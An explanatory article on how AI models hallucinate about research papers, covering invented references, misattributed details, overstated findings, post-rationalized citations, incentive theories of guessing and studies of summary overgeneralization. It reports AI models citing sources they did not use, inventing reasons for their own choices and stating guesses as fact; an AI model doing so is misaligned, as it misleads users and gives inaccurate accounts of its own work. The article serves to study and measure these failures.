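# Hallucination in AI answers about research papers: overstated claims and invented reasons

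## What goes wrong when a model answers questions about a paper

In research on AI language models, a hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact without support from the source it cites or any other evidence available to it. When a model answers a question about a research paper, it may cite a paper that doesn't exist, credit a real paper with a detail it lacks, restate a modest finding as a general law, or supply a reason that nobody gave. Researchers have measured all of these errors, often separately and under different definitions, so the results are hard to interpret until the terms are defined.

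A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts its parameters until probable continuations of a text receive high scores. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that nothing in this procedure restricts the output to true claims, or even to claims in the training text. A reference that looks right can therefore score as well as a real one. VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023) describes Galactica, a language model trained on data that included 48 million scientific papers. Meta withdrew its public demo on November 17, 2022, after three days online and an outcry over plausible but false output.

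The evidence available to a model depends on the task mode, the conditions under which it answers. When the model answers from memory, it has only what its parameters retain from training. When the user supplies the text by pasting or uploading it, the model has the paper in its input, though its parameters still shape every word of the answer. With web search, software fetches passages and adds them to the input, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. The fetched text may be only an abstract or a fragment. For example, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) noted in *HALLUHARD*, a test of long cited answers, that models could not directly open PDF files from the links that search returned.

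The remaining mode is a chain of agents, in which several model-driven programs pass work to one another. Deep research systems, which search, read and write a long cited report, often work this way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual roles: a searcher compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. The paper compares the process to a game of telephone, since both content and citations can change at each handover. The agent that writes the final sentence about a paper may have had only notes on a summary of it.

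### An invented trial and five answers

The trial and researchers in this example are invented. In "Amber Lenses and Daytime Sleep in Night-Shift Nurses" (2024), Marlow and Tan gave 40 nurses at one hospital either amber or clear glasses to wear on the way home from work. The abstract gives the result: "Over four weeks, nurses who wore amber lenses slept on average 24 minutes longer per day than nurses who wore clear lenses (95% confidence interval 3 to 45)." It ends with the remark that amber lenses may help nurses who work at night. Only the full text mentions that the nurses recorded their sleep in diaries, and it gives no reason for the choice of four weeks.

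A user asks a model about the evidence for amber glasses after night work. Here are five answers it might produce.

| Answer | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "In a four-week trial of 40 night-shift nurses at one hospital, Marlow and Tan (2024) found that those with amber lenses slept about 24 minutes longer a day than those with clear ones." | Accurate |
| "Marlow and Weiss, in 'Blue Light and Recovery Sleep' (2022), found that amber lenses added 24 minutes of sleep a day." | Reference failure: no such paper exists |
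| "Marlow and Tan (2024) used wrist monitors and found that nurses with amber lenses slept 24 minutes longer a day." | Content-grounding failure: the nurses kept diaries |
| "Marlow and Tan (2024) showed that amber glasses improve sleep in shift workers." | Overstatement |
| "Marlow and Tan (2024) chose four weeks because the body clock needs that long to adapt to new light." | Invented rationale: the paper contains no such reason |

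A reference failure means that the cited work does not exist or that its bibliographic details are wrong. Citing a nonexistent paper is much worse because it leaves the claim without a source, while a wrong year on a real paper only wastes a few minutes. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these two faults from each other and from abstention, in which the model declines to answer or admits that it does not know.

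In a content-grounding failure, the cited work does not support what the answer attributes to it. Fan and colleagues give a real example in which a model correctly referenced the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but described the questions as covering time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA's criteria in fact required answers that do not change over time.

Overstatement means reporting a real finding as stronger, broader or more certain than the paper does. The example in the table leaves out the size of the effect, the fact that the study covered a single hospital, and the hedge "may" (a hedge is a word or phrase that limits a claim). It also extends the finding from nurses to all shift workers. This is overgeneralization, the form of overstatement that widens scope. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*,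 looked for overgeneralization by checking for changes in wording, such as a past-tense result rewritten as a present-tense rule. Every overstatement is also a content-grounding failure, because the paper does not support the claim as stated. It still deserves its own name because the underlying finding is real, and a reader who checks the paper for amber lenses, night work and longer sleep will find all three.

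An invented rationale is a reason with no basis in the paper or in how the model produced its answer. The table shows a reason wrongly credited to researchers. A model can also give an invented reason for its own choices. For example, when a user asks why it picked this trial, it might answer that the trial was the largest available, even though the search didn't involve comparing trial sizes.

### Correct citations and faithful citations

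Suppose the model answers accurately, and the reader opens Marlow and Tan's paper and finds the 24 minutes. The answer then has citation correctness, meaning that the cited source supports the statement. It may still lack citation faithfulness, meaning that the model relied on the source it cites.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between citing a source that supports an answer and citing one the model actually used. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of Germany can produce "Berlin" from its parameters and then cite whichever retrieved page agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalization. To a reader, the result looks the same as an answer drawn from the page.

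To detect unfaithful citations, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the cited answers of Command R+, a model built for retrieval, and appended them to other documents, where they added no useful information. When they ran the questions again, the model cited the altered document in 12% of cases if it was a random document, and in 57% if it was a relevant one that the model had not cited before. The second figure measures how often the model cited a relevant document after a phrase was planted in it, not the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful. It does show that a matching phrase is often enough to attract a citation.

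Editing the fact gives a more direct test. In the invented trial, an experimenter would change 24 minutes to 42 throughout the supplied text and repeat the question. An answer of 42 must have come from the text, and an answer of 24 from memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) applies this test to six small open-weight models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, using factual questions. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) puts unfaithful citations at roughly one in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

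Answering from memory does little harm when the question is about the capital of Germany, because what the model remembers matches the text. But people often consult a research paper because its result might differ from the accepted view, and a model answering from memory is liable to repeat the accepted view and attribute it to the paper.

### What the abstract reveals

The abstract of Marlow and Tan's paper is enough to expose the overstated answer. It contains the number of minutes, the restriction to nurses and the word "may", and the answer has none of them. The reference failure needs even less, because a search for "Blue Light and Recovery Sleep" finds no paper at all. (Had the model garbled the details of a real paper, the reader would have to compare them with the bibliographic record.)

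The wrist monitors are harder to catch, because nothing in the abstract conflicts with them and they sound like ordinary equipment for a sleep study. Only the methods section shows that the study used diaries. Fan and colleagues observe that invented details of this kind are easy to miss without the full paper. Checking also seems to be slow. In their own work, two postgraduates needed around ten hours to extract and judge a little over 120 atomic claims (single checkable statements) from ten answers about research questions.

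An invented reason takes the most reading to check, because the reader has to establish that it appears nowhere in the paper. One sentence saying that the study used diaries is enough to refute the claim that it used wrist monitors. But to show that the body-clock explanation was invented, the reader has to go through the whole paper, and perhaps a supplement or a published protocol, without finding it. If the model invents a reason for its own choice of source, reading the paper won't help the reader check it.

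Abstracts also can't be used to check for overstatement when they are overstated too. King warns that they compress the authors' preferred conclusion and often omit limitations and detailed methods. James, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RIGOURATE*, built a system to score exaggeration in machine-learning papers because human authors claim more than their results support. If Marlow and Tan had written "amber lenses improve sleep in shift workers" in their abstract, a model could copy the sentence exactly and still mislead its user.

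### Unsupported claims and false ones

These checks can't show whether a claim is true. "Amber glasses improve sleep in shift workers" might be correct, and a trial of several thousand people might one day confirm it. The answer is at fault because a study of 40 nurses at one hospital cannot establish that claim. Marlow and Tan may have chosen four weeks with the body clock in mind, but nothing available to the model indicates that they did.

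*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines two standards that are often confused here. Under reference faithfulness, an answer fails if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under factual correctness, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or if a specific, checkable claim is untrue. The answer "24 minutes longer" meets both standards, but "24 minutes longer, according to wrist monitors" fails both, as does an answer that reports shorter sleep. The standards give different results when a correct answer adds something true that is not in Marlow and Tan's paper, such as that night workers generally sleep less than day workers. That answer is factually correct but not faithful to the reference. The added claim is not a hallucination, because other evidence supports it, though citing Marlow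 and Tan for it would be incorrect.

A paper can also support a claim that is false. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed testing whether a reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. They deliberately left out whether s is true. An answer that accurately reports the 24 minutes would pass even if that figure were a fluke of a small sample.

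### Why error rates from different studies do not line up

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked about his address, the model answers that he is fictional. A summarization specialist might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a specialist in general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues ask what a claimed 40% reduction in hallucinations would then measure.

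The measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on how a study defines hallucination and which model judges the answers. In a study by Valjakka and colleagues, a person checked 300 answers from the small model Mistral-7B for factual correctness and marked 51% as hallucinated. GPT-5.4 judged the same answers and marked about 99% when its instructions described faithfulness to a short reference answer, but about 59% when they described factual correctness. Claude Opus 4.7 marked about 54% under the first instructions and 52% under the second. Studies therefore need to state both their definition and their choice of judge.

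Studies of overstatement are split in a similar way. Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the conclusions in the original text, without asking whether those conclusions were warranted. James and colleagues scored claims against the evidence in the body of the paper. A summary that repeats an author's own exaggeration passes Peters and Chin-Yee's comparison but should fail the one James and colleagues used.

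Hallucination rates also depend on how hard the questions are and what is counted. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 family without web browsing. On their own research questions, GPT-5-thinking reached 87.3%, also without web search. Those questions drew partly on little-cited papers, and a claim counted as hallucinated if either its reference or its content failed the check, so the gap reflects the test at least as much as the model. Their benchmark also counted individual claims for research questions but whole responses for programming tasks. Details within a single method can change the rate too. When Abbas and colleagues replaced a date with one 2 to 5 years away, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when the new date was 120 to 200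 years away.

Some hallucination rates also count hedged errors together with confident ones. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Under other definitions, "I am not sure, but perhaps 42 minutes" can count the same as a flat "42 minutes", although only the hedged answer gives the reader a reason to check. Kim, Gal and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate and four reported having done so in their own work.

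## Why models guess about papers: theory and evidence from inside the model

On most tests, a model that answers "I am not sure" scores no higher than one that answers wrongly. This is central to the best-known theory of hallucination, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues set out in the preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The researchers argue that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a huge collection, makes some false statements almost unavoidable. They argue that later training could remove many of these, but developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing.

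Their example resembles a question about a research paper. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. GPT-4o answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated the dissertation to 2002. DeepSeek's R1 gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, and Llama 4 Scout gave a third title, at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong; Kalai finished in 2001. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that one widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles by itself.

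### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues begin with a task that looks easier than writing. A judge receives a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them plausible errors picked at random, and has to label each as valid or not. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every possible text. It labels a statement valid if the probability is above a cutoff of 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Their main theorem connects the two tasks:

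error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and their total probability in the training text.

The proof treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately. Suppose the model puts a false statement above the cutoff. That statement makes up 1/(2E) of the pile, because errors fill half of it in equal shares, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. Now suppose the model puts some true statements below the cutoff. There are at most V of them, so the model writes them with a total probability of at most V/E, even if they are much more common in the training text. A calibrated model gives everything below the cutoff the same total probability as the training text does,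 so the rest of that probability must go to false statements.

Both correction terms are usually small. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, which keeps V/E low. Training pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could fit its training text better just by scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down. The theorem also assumes that the training text contains no errors, so real models should do worse than the bound.

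How often a model makes errors depends on the kind of statement. Spelling follows patterns, and a model that has learned them can both recognize and produce correct spelling. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that hasn't seen a person's date of birth can only guess whether a given date is correct. It will misjudge half the time, which pushes the lower bound on its error rate when writing such dates toward 100%.

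To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher logs 100 birds, and 20 of them are of species logged only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text can be used to estimate the share of questions about facts that never appeared. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of them. The full theorem also subtracts δ and some smaller corrections, which come to about two percentage points for 100 million training examples.

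The model may reproduce every fact it saw once and still make this many errors, since the errors come from the facts it never saw. It could avoid them by answering "I don't know" to everything unfamiliar, but then it would no longer match its training text, where such questions often get an answer, and δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the view that all language models must hallucinate. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. They also cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between once-seen facts, calibration and hallucination.

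The theory explains errors about details inside papers better than it explains invented references. In the invented trial of amber glasses, the sleep diaries might appear only in one methods section, so a model answering from memory has little chance of knowing about them. Kalai and colleagues point out that few references should appear only once, because authors list their work on web pages and CVs and other papers cite it. Yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues explain this by saying that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Their explanation is plausible but post hoc, and the theorem gives no way to predict how many references a given model will invent.

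### The price of a wrong answer

After pretraining, developers train a model further, often to reduce hallucination, and compare versions by their benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give credit only for correct answers. Suppose a benchmark includes a question about how the nurses in Marlow and Tan's study recorded their sleep, and a model that has seen only the abstract gives "wrist monitors" a 40% chance of being right. The model would score 0.4 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining.

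Now suppose each wrong answer loses L points. A guess with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. For guessing to raise the expected score only when confidence is above t, this average must be zero at p = t, so L = t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The preprint has 2, but the *Nature* version has 3.) The wrist-monitor guess now scores 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so the model should abstain. A guess with 80% confidence would still average 0.2 points.

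The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. On the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right but only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but if a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies on a ten-point scale. An honest but unhelpful reply may get 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

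Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. If the search returns only an abstract and the question is about the methods, guessing still scores better than abstaining.

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, familiar from school exams. The *Nature* paper adds that a test should state the penalty in the question itself, an approach it calls an open rubric. A model can then guess freely when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. The researchers tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. On ordinary questions, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, from 49% to 42% for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When the questions stated a one-point penalty, all four models scored higher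 with the safeguard, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30.

The safeguard also raised accuracy slightly when the models were told that errors carried no penalty. But in that condition the researchers had changed it to pick the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, so the result is weak evidence about abstention. Telling a model the penalty for an error was not enough to make it cautious. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, and would have scored higher by not answering at all.

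Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state how much an error would matter to them, so tests with unstated rules are closer to everyday use. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that people who are used to confident answers would abandon a chatbot that often admitted ignorance. If Xing is right, developers would have a commercial reason to keep models guessing even if every benchmark changed. The experiment shows which scoring rule favors the safeguard, but it didn't involve training a model under either rule, so the claim that benchmarks cause hallucination to persist rests on the argument about incentives.

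### Knowing more and guessing less

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the company Artificial Analysis, measures recall and the ability to abstain separately. Its results can therefore be used to check whether the models that know the most also guess the least when they don't know. An AI agent wrote the 6,000 questions in the original version from academic and industry sources. They cover six domains, including health, law and science.

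Artificial Analysis' page for the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number of incorrect answers, partial answers and questions not attempted. The rate is easy to misread because it leaves out correct answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a hallucination rate of 100%. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which amounts to a one-point penalty for each incorrect answer.

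The table combines the leading result on that page, for Claude Fable 5.2, with three from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Numbers marked ≈ are calculated from the rounded published ones. The last column shows the net score with a 3-point penalty for each error.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score | Score at penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
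| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 | ≈43 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ≈5% | 11% | 54 | ≈44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 | ≈13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ≈48% | ≈2% | 4% | 46 | ≈42 |

Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but when it lacks the answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Argon answers the fewest correctly of the four and almost never gives a wrong answer. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 scores well above the others, but with a three-point penalty it scores about the same as both Gemini models. The models weren't told about the higher penalty and might have abstained more if they had been. Still, a user who would lose a day to a false detail about a paper has reason to prefer a different model than a user who can check each answer in a minute.

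This split already existed when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Grok 4 was the most accurate model, while Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 28%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge, since the very small LFM3-1.7B now has one of the lowest, at 8%. The rate can also change with reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

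Results from different versions of the benchmark should be compared with care. In September, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a hallucination rate of 15% for Argon on the original questions. A month later, its rate on the revised questions was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis (2026) explained in October that the revision removed questions that were too easy or already public, added new ones and fixed ambiguous ones. The company also includes the benchmark in its overall index of model intelligence, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. This partly meets what Kalai and colleagues asked for, although accuracy still counts twice as much.

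### A familiar name and a missing answer

Scores can't show how a model comes to answer or abstain. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used circuit tracing to study the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. This method breaks the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to respond to a recognizable concept, and estimates how strongly each feature affects others. The researchers then boost or suppress a feature to check whether the output changes as expected.

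Researchers found a group of features that are active by default when a user asks a question and that promote a reply such as "I can't answer that". Other features respond to familiar people and things and suppress this default. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his familiar name shuts off the default and the model answers basketball. It declines to answer when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. But when they artificially turned on the features for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

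In one case, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, it declined. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, even though the model could not recall a paper by him, and that the model then produced the most plausible title it had.

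Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported a similar mechanism in Google's Gemma 2 models in *Do I Know This Entity?*, so it probably isn't unique to Claude. They found internal directions that distinguish known from unknown films, songs, cities and athletes. By adjusting these directions, they could make a model refuse questions about known entities or invent facts about unknown ones. But both studies used fairly small models that are now old, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

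This work fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, which explains why a model would tend to guess. The circuit gives one way the model may misjudge when to stop guessing. Familiarity with a name is a convenient sign of knowledge, but it is unreliable for research papers, because a model's training data may mention an author or a title many times without including the methods section. We would therefore expect a model to invent more about an obscure real paper by a familiar author than about a made-up paper by an unfamiliar author.

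### When the paper is in front of the model

Overstatement is harder to explain this way. A model that has Marlow and Tan's abstract in its input and writes "amber glasses improve sleep in shift workers" isn't missing any information.

Kalai and colleagues' theorem still formally applies to overstated summaries, but it doesn't explain why the errors lean toward stronger claims. The theorem allows any set of texts to count as errors, so if overstated summaries are the errors, a model that can't tell them from accurate ones will write some. But a model that was merely bad at judging strength should understate findings about as often as it overstates them. The argument about test scores doesn't help much either. It predicts bluffs that are too specific, like the preprint's example of a student who writes "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn", whereas the overstated answer about amber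 glasses has lost its specifics.

Some of these errors may still be failures of recall, if the model answers from memory despite having the text, as the small models tested by Abbas and colleagues sometimes did. A good explanation of the other errors has to identify a cause that pushes them in one direction.

Human writing about science is an obvious possible source of overstated claims in AI answers. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the papers they announced. A third of the releases made exaggerated causal claims, and 40% gave more direct or explicit advice than the paper did. News stories were much more likely to exaggerate when the press release had done so. If a model learns to describe findings partly from such texts,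 it will learn to drop the qualifications. Kalai and colleagues also note that models reproduce errors from their training data, but they leave this out of their formal analysis.

That makes imitation likely, but does not show how much of the problem imitation causes. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models overgeneralized more often than the human experts who had summarized the same research, so models are not simply copying careful writers. They could be copying press releases and news reports, which far outnumber expert summaries. To find out, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on texts with and without the exaggeration.

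Another possible cause is preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. If raters like decisive answers, the model will learn to write them. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the comparisons developers use in this training and found that raters were biased against texts expressing uncertainty. That bias would favor overstated claims. An answer that says amber glasses "improve sleep" reads better than one with a confidence interval of 3 to 45 minutes, especially to a rater who hasn't opened the paper.

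Some evidence also suggests that later training can damage calibration. The preprint reprints OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities matched its rate of correct answers well before reinforcement learning and less well afterward. But those probabilities are for choosing among the letters A to D, and a model could be badly calibrated there and still preserve every "may" in an abstract. A more direct test would compare one model's summaries of the same papers before and after preference training, counting the hedges each summary drops from the paper and the new ones it adds.

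## Experiments on summaries of supplied papers

Peters and Chin-Yee gave ten models the text of research papers and asked for summaries. For most of the models, the conclusions in the summaries were broader than those in the papers.

Half of the 200 abstracts came from four leading medical journals, including *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM). The other half came from journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers added 100 full articles reporting clinical studies, each of which experts had already summarized for doctors in NEJM Journal Watch. They chose four models in January 2024 and tested six newer ones in March 2025. Altogether, the models wrote 4,300 summaries of abstracts and 600 of articles.

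### Three ways to broaden a conclusion

Two researchers labeled each text "generalized" if its conclusions had at least one of three features, and "restricted" if they had none. A third researcher, who didn't know which texts came from models, also labeled 100 of the texts. Agreement was high, with kappa (a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement) between 0.79 and 0.95.

The first feature is a generic, a sentence about a whole category with no quantifier such as "many" or "75%". One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. It also gave the two doses and reported no effect on body mass index. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B said that dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, and left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo.

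Changing the past tense to the present also counts as overstating a claim. According to one abstract, drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more premature heartbeats of a certain kind than avoiding caffeine. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them, which turns a result about the study's participants into a general claim about coffee.

The remaining feature is a recommendation. According to one abstract, the results supported using the Mediterranean diet in secondary prevention, meaning for people who already have heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach" for these patients. This changes the original conclusion much less than the dulaglutide summary did, but both summaries get the same label because it records only whether a text contains a broad conclusion, not how much the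 conclusion has changed.

### What the models did to medical abstracts

The table shows how many of each model's summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion. Of the original abstracts, 20 did. The simple prompt only asked for a summary, the step-by-step prompt told the model to take a deep breath and work through the problem in steps, and the accuracy prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies. A dash means the researchers did not run that combination of model and prompt.

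| Model | Simple prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – | – |

To get an overgeneralization rate, Peters and Chin-Yee subtracted the 20 originals from each count. In the study's best-known result, the rates for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 ranged from 26% (DeepSeek with the simple prompt) to 73% (Llama 3.3 with the accuracy prompt). The Claude models ranged from −1% to 20%. A Utrecht University press release, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, reported "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. But the researchers had judged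 only whether each conclusion was broader than the original, not whether it was accurate. Sumner and colleagues found this kind of misstatement in other university press releases.

Subtraction also hides summaries that changed claims in the opposite direction. With the simple prompt, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 restricted medical abstracts and narrowed only 3 of the 20 generalized ones. Claude 2's errors were more balanced. Across all 200 abstracts, it broadened 10 of the 92 restricted ones and narrowed 13 of the 108 generalized ones.

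The paper concludes that summaries from six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to generalize, and that newer models tended to be worse. The Claude models were not among the six, and the researchers recommended Claude for summarizing science. But the counts for Claude rise with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40. The last count, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is one below that of ChatGPT-4.5, which is among the six. The p-values were 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5, and neither meets the paper's stricter threshold of 0.025 for these comparisons. It would be safer to say that five models clearly generalized more than the abstracts and that the results for these two were borderline.

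Of the 200 original abstracts, 108 already had generalized conclusions. Only 20 of those were medical, so the other 88 were among the 100 abstracts from science journals. Subtracting the medical counts in the same way gives 88 generalized summaries of the science abstracts for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91 for GPT-4 Turbo, 83 for Llama 2 and 86 for Claude 2. These four models therefore showed almost no net overgeneralization outside medicine. The researchers did not test the six newer models on the science abstracts.

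The count had little room to rise because 88 abstracts were already labeled generalized, so this doesn't mean that the models summarized *Nature* more faithfully than *The Lancet*. In the invented trial of amber glasses, the abstract ends with a generic, present-tense remark about nurses who work at night, so the coders would probably have labeled the abstract generalized. A summary claiming that "amber glasses improve sleep in shift workers" would then not have raised the count.

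### What "nearly five times" means

For the full articles, the researchers could compare the models with human experts. They used logistic regression, which works with the odds that a summary contains a generalized conclusion. These odds are the probability that it does divided by the probability that it doesn't.

odds = p / (1 − p)

The regression adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds. Switching from an expert's summary to a model's adds 1.579, and undoing the logarithm turns this sum into a multiplication:

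exp(1.579) = 4.85

The odds of containing a generalized conclusion are 4.85 times as high for a model's summary as for an expert's, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.06 to 7.70. The paper and the press release both describe this as nearly five times as likely, which is true of the odds but not of the probability. Suppose that 30% of expert summaries contained a generalized conclusion. Their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 2.08 for the models' summaries, or a probability of 68%. Generalized conclusions would then be a little over twice as common in the models' summaries, which is still a large difference.

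The 4.85 is also an average over very different models. Four of the six sets of article summaries came from versions of GPT-4, and the other two from ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds ratio for GPT-4 Turbo, used through its programming interface, was about 2 (a coefficient of 0.728). It was about 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek, though these estimates are rough because each model wrote only 100 summaries. No Claude model was tested in this comparison. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles, so it is possible to condense these papers without broadening their claims.

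### Asking for accuracy

In this study, asking for an accurate summary made generalized conclusions more likely. The accuracy prompt multiplied the odds of a generalized conclusion by about 1.9 compared with the simple prompt (coefficient 0.640). The count of such conclusions rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell instead, from 31 to 24. It was the only Claude model given the prompt, and a difference of seven abstracts could be chance, so this is weak evidence that the instruction helps Claude. The result does show that the effect depends on the model. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that the prompt backfires in the same way that telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this.

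The researchers also varied temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature 0, a model almost always picks the most probable token. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7 (the coefficient was −1.432, and exp(−1.432) ≈ 0.24). If half of the summaries were generalized at 0.7, about 19% would be generalized at 0. The researchers therefore recommend temperature 0 where a user can set it, but most people who use chatbots through a website can't.

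The closest later experiment casts doubt on both results. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured whether models changed how certain a text sounded when they rewrote it. Moving from their usual setting to temperature 0 increased these changes by 9% to 20%, mostly by making texts sound more certain. The increase was largest for Llama 3.3 70B, which Peters and Chin-Yee had also tested. Certainty and scope are different, so the findings on each may be correct, but together they make temperature 0 a doubtful general remedy.

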